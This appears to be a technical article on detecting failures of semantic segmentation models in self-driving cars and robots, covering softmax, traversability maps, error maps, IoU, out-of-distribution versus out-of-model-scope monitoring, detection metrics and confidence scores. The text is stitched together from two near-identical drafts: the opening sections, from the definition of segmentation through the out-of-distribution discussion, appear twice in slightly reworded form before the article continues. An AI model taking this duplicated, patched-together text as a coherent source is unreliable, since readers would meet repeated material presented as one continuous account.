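# Detecting Failures of Semantic Segmentation Models in Driving and Robotics

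## What does a segmentation model do, and what counts as a failure?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. Cars, trains, drones, farm machines and mobile robots use the labels to work out where they can safely go. Neural networks segment images well, but they make mistakes, and their output often looks just as confident when it is wrong. A failure detector is a second component that flags, at run time, where a segmentation model's output is likely to be wrong. This is hard because a moving vehicle has only the image and the model's output, whereas researchers in the laboratory can compare the output with labels that people drew by hand, known as the ground truth.

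### From pixels to a path

In a street photograph 2048 pixels wide and 1024 high, a person stands at the kerb next to a lamp post, and a box that fell off a lorry lies in the lane ahead. If the model uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, the network computes 19 numbers, called logits, for each of the 2,097,152 pixels, one per class. A higher logit means that the pixel and its surroundings better match what the network learned to associate with that class.

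The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If z(c) is the logit of class c, its softmax value is

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)),

where the sum runs over every class k on the list. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a model with only three classes, and a pixel of asphalt with logits of 6 for road, 4 for pavement and 1 for car. The softmax values come to 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The model picks the largest, and doing so at every pixel produces the label map, an image-sized grid with one class per pixel.

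Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a pixel with logits of 2, 0 and −3 gets the same three values as the asphalt, although every class matches it less well. The values also have to sum to one, so softmax divides all the probability for each pixel of the fallen box among 19 wrong classes and cannot indicate that none of them fits.

A planner needs a map of the ground around the vehicle, seen from above, so the label map has to be converted from the camera's perspective. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for a robot that raced down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. Each class c gets a weight w(c) between 0 (keep off) and 1 (ride here), and the traversability of a pixel is the weighted sum Σ w(c)p(c). Before the softmax, the software divides the logits by a temperature, a constant that sets how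 strongly the top class dominates. With weights of 1 for road, 0.5 for pavement and 0 for car, and a temperature of 1, the asphalt pixel scores 0.935. The software then projects each cell of a 15-by-15-metre ground grid into the image, looks up the traversability there, and stores it with the height that the laser scanner measured. The controller reads this grid 50 times a second but never receives the camera image, so a mislabelled pixel reaches it only as a wrong traversability value in a cell.

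Other systems combine the labels differently. In *CATNAV* (2026), a robot navigation system whose classes come from text prompts, each pixel takes the risk value of its highest-scoring class, and each ground cell keeps the highest risk found at any height above it. This rule is cautious, but a pixel where no class scores above a set threshold gets a risk value of zero, so an object that matches none of the prompts adds no risk to the map. By contrast, the network used by Jenelten and colleagues also outputs a confidence value for each pixel, and observations with low confidence count for less in the grid.

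### Where segmentation sits in 2026

Some machines on sale work much like this. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) reported that the tractor's network sorted every pixel into one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, and the implement behind the tractor. The tractor stopped for any unknown object within about ten metres. John Deere now advertises a system with sixteen cameras that decides in about 100 milliseconds whether an area is safe to drive over. Autoware Foundation's *Software Configuration* describes open-source driving software for cars, which includes separate segmentation networks for foreground objects, roadworks and the drivable road surface.

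The larger car projects have moved towards end-to-end training, which uses driving errors to adjust the whole system at once, from sensor input to planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* traces this shift at Tesla, Wayve and Waymo. Some end-to-end designs use segmentation only during training. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used a segmentation network to mark sky, vegetation and buildings in the training images so that the driving network would learn to suppress them, then discarded the segmentation network. This raised the driving scores of all six models they tried by 0.31 to 1.01 points (their main model scored 46.3 without this training). Simply masking out the background at test time brought no gain. *NTR* (2026) also uses masks only in training. Some of those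 masks mislabel people in advertisements as real pedestrians, but these errors affect only the quality of the training. Such a car produces no label map on the road, so a detector that checks label maps cannot be used on it.

Elsewhere, systems still produce explicit outputs, largely to allow safety checks. *RCT-AD* (2026) describes a trend towards feeding semantic information straight into the features that the planner uses, whereas earlier systems often predicted it separately. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs objects, semantic attributes and road layout elements, partly so that the company can validate the model's behaviour while it drives. A separate onboard layer checks the planned paths. NVIDIA pairs a safety-certified perception and planning stack with an end-to-end one. Neither company says how much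 its system depends on per-pixel labels, so it is unclear how far research on segmentation failures applies to their vehicles.

An explicit map helps a safety check only where the map is right. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes a guard that steers an end-to-end planner's paths away from cells that the planner's own bird's-eye map marks as off-road. In simulation, the guard acted in only 27 of the 113 cases where the car left the road, mostly because the map did not show the edge that the car was about to cross. The guard relied on the same prediction that had failed, which is an argument for a detector that takes both the labels and the image as input.

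### How the labels go wrong

The person at the kerb is the simplest case. The list of classes includes people and the light is good, but the network gives the person's pixels the same label as the lamp post, "pole". *Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this same mistake to illustrate a segmentation failure. The mistake matters because a planner can treat a pole as stationary.

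None of the network's classes is correct for the box in the lane, but the network must still assign it one. If it labels the box as road, the box won't appear on the planner's map. If it labels the box as car, the label is just as wrong, but the vehicle will probably brake. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, name lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as obstacles that a vehicle must react to even if its training data never contained them.

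Whether an object counts as unknown depends on the class list and, in some datasets, on where the object is. *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving dataset, defines anomalies as unknown physical obstacles that pose a collision or navigation risk, such as office chairs, backpacks, shopping carts and wooden boards. Bus shelters and benches that stand permanently off the road are also missing from its list of known classes, but it labels them "other object" rather than anomalies.

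Broader classes can reduce this problem. Autoware's *SceneSeg* network learns only three classes: foreground objects, background and drivable road. A loose tyre then doesn't need its own class, though the network can still mistake it for road.

Rain, glare and darkness cause a different kind of problem, in which the right class is on the list but the pixels carry less evidence for it. The usual measure of the damage is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union. On validation images from Mapillary Vistas, a varied set of street photographs, *SceneSeg* reaches an IoU of 60.9% for foreground objects. This falls to 46.9% on ACDC and 35.7% on MUSES, two datasets of bad weather and night driving. For drivable road, the figures are 85.7%, 74.4% and 70.8% in the same order. All three datasets also contributed training images, so bad weather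 was not new to the network. Some of the gap may come from differences in cameras and places. Darkness does not always make performance worse. An engineering director at Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology told Vision Systems Design that the tractor performs better at night, when its own lights give steady illumination, than by day, when sun and shadows shift.

These cases overlap, since a wet lens may cause the model to label a person as a pole. They are still worth distinguishing because they call for different responses. A vehicle can steer around a box once it has located the box, whereas a washed-out image is a reason to slow down everywhere.

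### What a detector is asked to produce

Xia and colleagues treated wrong labels and unknown objects within one framework, and they define three outputs for a detector.

The error map is an image-sized grid that scores how likely each pixel's predicted label is to be wrong. Its target value is 1 where the predicted label differs from the true one and 0 where they agree. To train a detector, engineers compute these targets by running the segmentation model on images with hand-drawn labels and comparing its predictions with those labels. On the road, the detector has to estimate the error map without hand-drawn labels.

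A second output is a prediction of each class's IoU for the image as a whole, again without ground truth. For a class l,

IoU(l) = |pixels predicted l ∩ pixels truly l| / |pixels predicted l ∪ pixels truly l|.

If people cover 10,000 pixels and the model marks 9,000 pixels as person, 8,000 of them correctly, the union is 11,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.73. The average over all classes is the mean IoU, or mIoU. A low predicted IoU is a sign that the model has segmented a class badly in this image, but it doesn't show where. IoU also barely changes when the model misses a small object inside a large region. Suppose the road covers 700,000 pixels and the model labels them all correctly, but also labels the 2,000 pixels of the fallen box as road. The IoU for road is then 700,000 / 702,000, or 0.997, so even a very accurate prediction of it would not reveal the box.

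The remaining task, anomaly segmentation, is to mark the pixels of objects that belong to none of the model's classes. A perfect error map would include these pixels, because any label the model gives them is wrong, but researchers usually treat the tasks separately. For example, Xia and colleagues tested error maps on Cityscapes and anomaly segmentation on another dataset, StreetHazards. Terminology also varies. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" only for a rare example of a known class, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and call the search for unknown classes out-of-distribution segmentation.

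### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch any input on which the particular model it monitors gives a wrong answer. They call these inputs out-of-model-scope, and argue for detecting them rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. Using OOD detection to find failures assumes that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

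They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs x for which its answer, f(x), equals the correct answer, Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside that set and for none inside it. Replacing the network with a better one changes the scope, and therefore the perfect monitor. Whether an input is OOD, by contrast, depends on the training data and not on the network.

One difference between an out-of-distribution (OOD) input and a failure is that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Guérin and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the ordinary test images and still right on 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected every image brightened by that amount would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one. Accuracy fell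 to 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at four, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD. The same problem can arise in street scenes. Snow may be new to a segmentation model that still labels the whole road correctly, and a vehicle that stopped only because the snow was unfamiliar would stop unnecessarily.

They also differ on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The same classifier failed on 6.3% of the unaltered test images, and even on 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. The person beside the lamp post, in ordinary daylight, is another example. An OOD monitor that works as intended accepts this image, and the mistake reaches the planner. Errors on familiar inputs make a system less safe, whereas false alarms on unfamiliar ones make it less available. In the group's experiments, even a perfect OOD detector let many errors on familiar inputs through.

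Only the second gap exists for objects of an unknown class, because the model has no correct label to give them. Anomaly segmentation therefore targets real errors, but only those on objects of unknown classes.

I think the argument is right about what should count as success, though it does not settle what a given robot should look for.

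## What does a segmentation model do, and what counts as a failure?

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. Cars, trains, drones, farm machines and mobile robots use the labels to work out where they can safely go. Neural networks do this task well, but their output often looks just as confident when it is wrong. A failure detector is a second component that flags, at run time, where a segmentation model's output is likely to be wrong. Detecting failures is hard because a moving vehicle has only the image and the model's output, without the hand-drawn labels, known as the ground truth, that researchers use to check a model in the laboratory.

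### From pixels to a path

In a street photograph 2048 pixels wide and 1024 high, a person stands at the kerb next to a lamp post, and a box that fell off a lorry lies in the lane ahead. In this example, the model's list holds the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes. For each of the 2,097,152 pixels, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means that the pixel and its surroundings better match what the network learned to associate with that class.

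The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If z(c) is the logit of class c, its softmax value is

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)),

where the sum runs over every class k on the list. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a model with only three classes, and a pixel of asphalt with logits of 6 for road, 4 for pavement and 1 for car. The softmax values come to 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The model picks the largest, and doing so at every pixel produces the label map, an image-sized grid with one class per pixel.

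Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a pixel with logits of 2, 0 and −3 gets the same three values as the asphalt, although every class matches it less well. The values must also sum to one, so the output cannot show that no class fits. For each pixel of the fallen box, softmax divides the whole probability among 19 classes, none of which is right.

A planner needs to know what lies on the ground around the vehicle, so the software must transfer the labels from the camera image to a map seen from above. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera et al., 2026) describes each step for a robot that raced down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. Before the softmax, the software divides the logits by a temperature, a constant that sets how strongly the top class dominates. Each class c has a weight w(c) between 0 (keep off) and 1 (ride here), and a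 pixel's traversability is Σ w(c)p(c). With weights of 1 for road, 0.5 for pavement and 0 for car, and a temperature of 1, the asphalt pixel scores 0.935. The software then projects each cell of a 15-by-15-metre ground grid into the image, looks up the traversability there, and stores it with the height measured by the laser scanner. The controller reads this grid 50 times a second but never receives the camera image, so a mislabelled pixel reaches it only as a wrong traversability value in a cell.

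Other systems combine the labels differently. In *CATNAV* (2026), a robot navigation system whose classes come from text prompts, each pixel takes the risk value of its highest-scoring class, and each ground cell keeps the highest risk at any height above it. This rule is cautious, but a pixel where no class scores above a set threshold gets a risk value of zero, so an object that matches none of the prompts adds nothing to the map. Jenelten and colleagues handle uncertainty more carefully. Their network also outputs a confidence value for each pixel, and low-confidence observations count for less in the grid.

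### Where segmentation sits in 2026

Some machines on sale follow this chain closely. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) reported that the tractor's network sorted every pixel into one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, and the implement behind it. The tractor stopped for any unknown object within about ten metres. John Deere now advertises a system with sixteen cameras that decides in about 100 milliseconds whether an area is safe to drive over. For cars, the open-source driving software described in Autoware Foundation's *Software Configuration* includes separate segmentation networks for foreground objects, roadworks and the drivable road surface.

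The larger car projects have moved towards end-to-end training, which uses driving errors to adjust the whole system at once, from sensor input to planned path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* traces this shift at Tesla, Wayve and Waymo. Some end-to-end designs use segmentation only during training. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation network to mark sky, vegetation and buildings in the training images, so that the driving network would learn to suppress them, and removed the segmentation network after training. This raised the driving scores of all six models they tried by 0.31 to 1.01 points (their main model scored 46.3 without it). Masking out the background only at test time brought no gain. *NTR* (2026) also uses masks only in training. Some of those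 masks mislabel people in advertisements as real pedestrians, but these errors affect only the quality of the training. Cars built this way produce no label map on the road, so a detector that checks label maps cannot be used on them.

Other driving systems still produce explicit outputs, in large part for safety checking. *RCT-AD* (2026) describes a trend towards feeding semantic information directly into the features that the planner uses, whereas earlier systems often predicted it as an auxiliary output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, partly so that the company can validate the model's behaviour while it drives. A separate onboard layer checks the planned paths. NVIDIA pairs a safety-certified perception and planning stack with an end-to-end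 one. Neither company's description specifies how much its system relies on per-pixel labels, so it is unclear how far research on segmentation failures applies to their vehicles.

An explicit map helps a safety check only where the map is right. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes a guard that moves an end-to-end planner's paths away from cells that the planner's own bird's-eye map marks as off-road. In simulation, the guard acted in only 27 of the 113 cases where the car left the road. Usually, the map did not show the edge the car was about to cross. The guard relied on the same prediction that had failed, which is a good reason to use a detector that compares the prediction with the image.

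### How the labels go wrong

In the clearest case, the network gives the person at the kerb the same label as the lamp post, even though its list has a class for people and the light is good. *Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this mistake, a person labelled as a pole, to illustrate a segmentation failure. The mistake matters because a planner can treat a pole as stationary.

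The network has to assign the box in the lane to one of its known classes, and none of them is correct. If it chooses road, the box will be missing from the planner's map. If it chooses car, the label is also wrong, but the vehicle will probably brake. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) names lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as obstacles that a vehicle must react to even if its training data never contained them.

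Whether an object counts as unknown depends on the class list and, in some datasets, on where the object is. *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving dataset, defines anomalies as unknown physical obstacles that pose a collision or navigation risk, such as office chairs, backpacks, shopping carts and wooden boards. Bus shelters and benches that stand permanently off the road are also missing from its list of known classes, but the dataset labels them "other object" rather than anomalies.

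Using broader classes can reduce this problem. Autoware's *SceneSeg* network learns only three classes: foreground objects, background and drivable road. A loose tyre then needs no class of its own, though the network can still misclassify it as road.

Rain, glare and darkness cause a different problem, in which the right class is on the list but the pixels carry less evidence for it. The drop in accuracy is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union. On validation images from Mapillary Vistas, a varied collection of street photographs, *SceneSeg* reaches an IoU of 60.9% for foreground objects. This falls to 46.9% on ACDC and 35.7% on MUSES, two datasets of bad weather and night driving. For drivable road, the figures are 85.7%, 74.4% and 70.8%. All three datasets also contributed training images, so the network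 had already seen bad weather, and some of the gap may come from differences in cameras and places. Darkness does not always hurt performance. Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, told Vision Systems Design that the tractor performs better at night, under its own steady lights, than by day, when sun and shadows shift.

These cases overlap, since a wet lens may be why the model labelled a person as a pole. They are still worth separating because they call for different reactions. A vehicle can steer round a box once it has located it, whereas a washed-out image is a reason to slow down everywhere.

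### What a detector has to produce

Xia and colleagues treated wrong labels and unknown objects within one framework, and they define three outputs for a detector.

The error map scores how likely each pixel's predicted label is to be wrong. To train a detector, engineers run the segmentation model on images with hand-drawn labels and mark each pixel 1 where the predicted label differs from the true one and 0 where they agree. On the road, the detector has to estimate the error map without hand-drawn labels.

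Another output is a prediction of each class's IoU for the image as a whole, again without ground truth. For a class l,

IoU(l) = |pixels predicted l ∩ pixels truly l| / |pixels predicted l ∪ pixels truly l|.

Suppose people cover 10,000 pixels and the model labels 9,000 pixels as person, 8,000 of them correctly. The union is then 11,000 pixels, and the IoU is 8,000 / 11,000, or 0.73. The average over all classes is the mean IoU, or mIoU. A low predicted IoU is a sign that the model has segmented a class badly in this image, but it doesn't show where the error is. IoU also barely changes when the model misses a small object inside a large region. Suppose the road covers 700,000 pixels and the model labels them all correctly, but also labels the fallen box, which covers 2,000 pixels, as road. The IoU for road is then 700,000 / 702,000, or 0.997, so even a perfect prediction of the IoU would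 not reveal the box.

Anomaly segmentation means marking the pixels of objects that belong to none of the model's classes. A perfect error map would include these pixels, because any label the model gives them is wrong. But Xia and colleagues built and tested the two separately, using Cityscapes for error maps and StreetHazards for anomaly segmentation. Shoeb and colleagues instead reserve "anomaly" for a rare example of a known class, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and call the search for unknown classes out-of-distribution segmentation.

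### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch any input on which the particular model it monitors gives a wrong answer. They call such inputs out-of-model-scope. They reject out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the model's training data, as the target. Looking for OOD inputs seems a natural way to detect failures if one assumes that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable on others.

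They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside the scope and for none inside it. Replacing the network will probably change the scope, and therefore the perfect monitor, but whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, not on the network.

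A model can handle an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input correctly. Guérin and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. One classifier was right on 93.7% of the ordinary test images, and on 80.4% when they brightened the images by a factor of two. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one. Accuracy fell to 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four, with no obvious point on that scale where OOD begins. The same problem arises in street scenes. Snow may be new to a model that still labels the whole road correctly, and a vehicle that stops for every unfamiliar input would then stop unnecessarily.

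They also differ on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The same classifier failed on 6.3% of the unaltered test images and on 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. The person beside the lamp post, in ordinary daylight, is another example. An OOD monitor working as designed accepts this image, and the mistake reaches the planner. In the group's experiments, even a perfect OOD detector let errors through. Such missed errors make a system less safe, whereas false alarms on unfamiliar inputs make it less available.

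The model cannot correctly label an object that has no class of its own, so such an object is never a harmless novelty in this sense. Anomaly segmentation therefore looks for real errors, but only some of them.

The argument is persuasive about what should count as success, but the right signal still depends on the robot. Jenelten and colleagues designed their confidence value to detect unfamiliar content and ignore ordinary ambiguity, which is concentrated at the borders between classes. Their network can adapt to a new place from 20 labelled images, so unfamiliar terrain is its main danger, while errors at the borders tend to average out as the grid collects more frames. A complete error map would also flag all those border pixels.

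### Scoring the detector

A detector gives each pixel a score and flags the pixels that score above a chosen threshold. The pixels it should flag are called positives, and the rest are normal. Recall is the share of positives that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are positives. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags.

In the earlier photograph, the positives are the 2,000 pixels of the fallen box. Suppose that at some threshold the detector reaches 95% recall with a false positive rate of 1%. It then flags 1,900 pixels of the box, but also about 20,950 of the image's 2,095,152 normal pixels. The precision is therefore 1,900 / (1,900 + 20,950), or about 8%, so more than nine in ten flagged pixels are false alarms. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

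Researchers usually want to judge a detector across many thresholds rather than at one arbitrary threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of precision and recall values that form a curve. The area under this curve is called the AUPR (also AP or AUPRC), and higher is better. Shoeb and colleagues prefer it to the older area under the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, so its area makes a detector look better than it is when positives are rare, as the 1% above did.

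Interpreting an AUPR requires knowing which pixels count as positive. A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected precision equal to the share of positives, whatever the threshold. For the box, that is about 0.1%. For a model that mislabels 5% of its pixels, the random score is 5% if the mislabelled pixels are the positives and 95% if the correctly labelled ones are. Xia and colleagues report both versions, as AUPR-Error and AUPR-Success respectively, and use AUPR-Error as their main measure.

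FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the positive pixels. Lower is better, and the detector in the worked example has an FPR95 of 1%. Shoeb and colleagues consider FPR95 more closely tied to safety than AUPR, and they pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing either metric. Pooling lets large objects outweigh small ones. Suppose a second obstacle, close to the camera, covers 40,000 pixels. A detector could flag all of it, miss the 2,000-pixel box entirely, and still reach a recall of 40,000 / 42,000, just over 95%. Some benchmarks therefore add component-level scores, which count whole objects found or missed.

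## Do confidence scores and error-predicting networks find the mistakes?

The failure detector that requires the least computation needs no second network. The segmentation model already computes a logit for every class at every pixel, and a simple formula converts these logits into a score for how doubtful each pixel's label is. Such scores catch a fair share of ordinary mistakes, where the model confuses two classes it knows, but they do badly on objects it never learned. Networks trained to predict errors usually do somewhat better, but a good segmentation model makes few errors to train them on.

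### Scores from a single pass

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, on both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. This score is the probability the model gives its predicted class, and a low value is treated as a warning. They cautioned that the value is misleading on its own because wrong answers often get high probabilities too. The score is still useful for detecting errors if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

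Entropy uses the whole probability distribution instead of only its largest value. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. The maximum logit and the energy are computed directly from the logits, without softmax. The table gives all four scores for two pixels in a three-class model, with signs chosen so that a higher value is more suspicious.

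| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max p(c) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(c) log p(c) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximum logit | −max z(c) | −2 | −12 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp z(c) | −2.41 | −12.41 |

Both pixels have a top probability of about 0.67, and the first two scores do not distinguish them because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, can be informative. If asphalt usually produces a top logit of 12 and a cardboard box produces 2, the maximum logit separates them even when "road" leads by the same margin in both. The energy has a similar rationale, which Shoeb and colleagues explain by treating the logits as an unnormalised joint probability of image and label. Summing over the labels then gives a measure of how plausible the input is under any class.

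Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that unknown objects get low logits. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax values, which stay the same if every logit rises or falls by the same amount. Only experiments can show whether the overall logit level helps detect unknown objects, and the result can differ between networks.

### Running the model several times

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles look for disagreement. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If engineers leave it on at run time, each pass over the same image gives a slightly different output. An ensemble gets its variety from several networks, each trained from a different random start. Either way, the detector has T sets of probabilities for a pixel. For each class, it computes the mean and the variance,

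μ = (1/T) Σ p(t) and σ² = (1/(T−1)) Σ (p(t) − μ)²,

where p(t) is the probability from pass t. The score is then either the variance or the entropy of the mean.

The extra passes make it possible, at least in principle, to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data: a pixel on the edge of a kerb may be half road and half pavement, and more training images would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. Someone searching for unknown objects wants the epistemic part. The two add up:

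entropy of the mean = average entropy of the single outputs + mutual information.

The average entropy measures the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much the outputs disagree, stands for the epistemic part.

Two networks that classify pixels as road or pavement can produce the same average prediction for different reasons. At the kerb, both networks might give each class a probability of 0.5. On a strange object, one might give road a probability of 1 while the other gives pavement a probability of 1. In both cases the mean is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. The uncertainty at the kerb is all aleatoric, because the networks agree completely, while the uncertainty on the strange object is all epistemic, because it comes from their disagreement. A detector that uses only the entropy of the mean flags both pixels equally, which is why Shoeb and colleagues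 consider it unreliable for finding unknown objects. Disagreement can't be measured with a single network, which provides only one set of probabilities. Shoeb and colleagues also note that even with several networks, the two kinds of uncertainty are often strongly correlated and hard to separate.

The mixture does less harm when the goal is to find wrong labels, because an ambiguous kerb pixel is more likely than most to have the wrong label, even though it is not an unknown object.

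### Results on unknown objects

Shoeb and colleagues compared published results on two test sets of road obstacles, counting obstacle pixels as positives. The obstacle track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has 327 images that look quite unlike Cityscapes, including some taken at night or in snow. On this track, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUPR of 15.7%, Monte Carlo dropout 4.9% and an ensemble 1.1%, while the best method in the survey reached 95.1%. Catching 95% of the obstacle pixels with the ensemble meant also flagging 77% of the normal ones.

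The 1.1% does not show how well ensembles work in general, because the survey ranks complete systems rather than scores computed on one shared network. Other tests give a different order. On LostAndFound, whose images resemble Cityscapes in camera, lighting and location, dropout beat softmax by 36.8% to 30.1%, although the ensemble again came last with 2.9%. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) ran the methods on the same segmentation network and found that an ensemble of three beat softmax on all three of its datasets. Disagreement can still fail to reveal a mistake, plausibly because networks that learned the same class list from the same images may all label a fallen box as road.

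Simple scores can work better with a stronger encoder. Shoeb and colleagues tested them on a model that combined DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder, with a decoder and reached 83% mIoU on Cityscapes. The maximum logit achieved an AUPR of 42.7% on the obstacle track and 60.2% on LostAndFound. They conclude that scores without softmax normalisation do much better. Their figures support this on LostAndFound, where softmax entropy reached only 36.9%. On the obstacle track, however, entropy also scored 42.7%, so the improvement over the older 15.7% probably comes more from the encoder than from the choice of score. The maximum logit was still better at finding whole obstacles on that track, with a component-level F1 score (which combines objects found with false alarms) of 21.9%, against 15.0% for entropy.

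Scores for single pixels are noisy, and one remedy is to combine the scores of neighbouring or similar pixels. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) groups the pixels of an image into five clusters, on the grounds that most Cityscapes images contain four or five active categories. It counts a pixel as uncertain if its maximum logit is below 1.5, and flags a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels are uncertain. The method needs no training, but the 1.5 threshold comes from one network's logits on Cityscapes, so another network would need its own.

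An early paper, *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), adapted methods for detecting unfamiliar images so that they would detect unfamiliar pixels. Every method did significantly worse than its image-level version, and the ranking of the methods changed.

### Results on ordinary mistakes

Softmax confidence is harder to beat when the correct class is one the network can predict. In the Cityscapes tests by Xia and colleagues, it reached an AUPR-Error of 50.3% on FCN-8, an older segmentation network, slightly ahead of dropout. On the unknown objects in StreetHazards, it reached an AUPR of only 6.6%.

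Part of that gap comes from the metric, because AUPR falls when positives are rarer. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on how rare they are. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive pixel gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Softmax reached an AUROC of 91.5% on the Cityscapes errors and 87.7% on the StreetHazards objects. It therefore ranked pixels less well for unknown objects, but the difference was much smaller than the AUPRs of 50.3% and 6.6% suggest. The low precision on unknown objects is still a problem for a vehicle.

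The rest of the difference arises because softmax keeps only the gaps between logits and discards their overall level. When a network confuses road with pavement, the logits of the two classes are often close together, so the softmax probability is low. An unknown object can match every class poorly and still match one clearly better than the rest. That class then gets a high softmax probability, even though the low overall level of the logits is evidence of a problem.

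Tests on image classification support the same conclusion. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields that had rarely been tested against one another. The failures came from corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The maximum softmax probability performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat it across medical datasets, and concluded that how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs does not reliably indicate how well it detects errors. Neither comparison involved segmentation, where a detector can also use a pixel's surroundings.

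In a more recent test, *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) attached a light decoder to the encoder of SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation model. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty with the plain softmax entropy of the single model. On ordinary Cityscapes images, the best method was a variant of the ensemble that needs less computation because its ten decoders share one encoder. It slightly reduced segmentation accuracy and made the model substantially slower. Softmax entropy ranked fourth of the five. The test was lenient, though, because it set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty. This flags half of all pixels as uncertain, which is too many for a vehicle to act on.

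Last place went to evidential learning, which tries to keep the information that softmax loses. The network outputs an amount of evidence e(c) ≥ 0 for each of C classes, and the uncertainty is

u = C / Σ (e(c) + 1).

Evidence of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes gives an uncertainty u of 3/6, or 0.5, whereas evidence of 12, 11 and 10 gives 3/36, or 0.08. The method did worst on every metric on Cityscapes, although the idea fits the problem well. Landgraf and colleagues had to use a separate output head to predict the evidence because segmentation accuracy collapsed when both tasks shared one.

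### Learning the probability of the true class

All the scores so far use a fixed formula. The alternative is to train a second network on examples of right and wrong labels. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) noted in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the maximum softmax probability tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong, because it is always the largest value. They proposed the true class probability, which is the probability the model gave to the correct class. If a model gives a pavement pixel 0.876 for road, 0.118 for pavement and 0.006 for car, the maximum softmax probability is 0.876 even though the model is wrong, while the true class probability is 0.118.

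Because the class probabilities sum to one, the predicted label must be right if the true class has a probability above 1/2, since no other class can exceed it. If the true class has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so the label is wrong. For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, 1/K is about 0.053. Between these limits the label can be right or wrong, although Corbière and colleagues found little overlap in practice.

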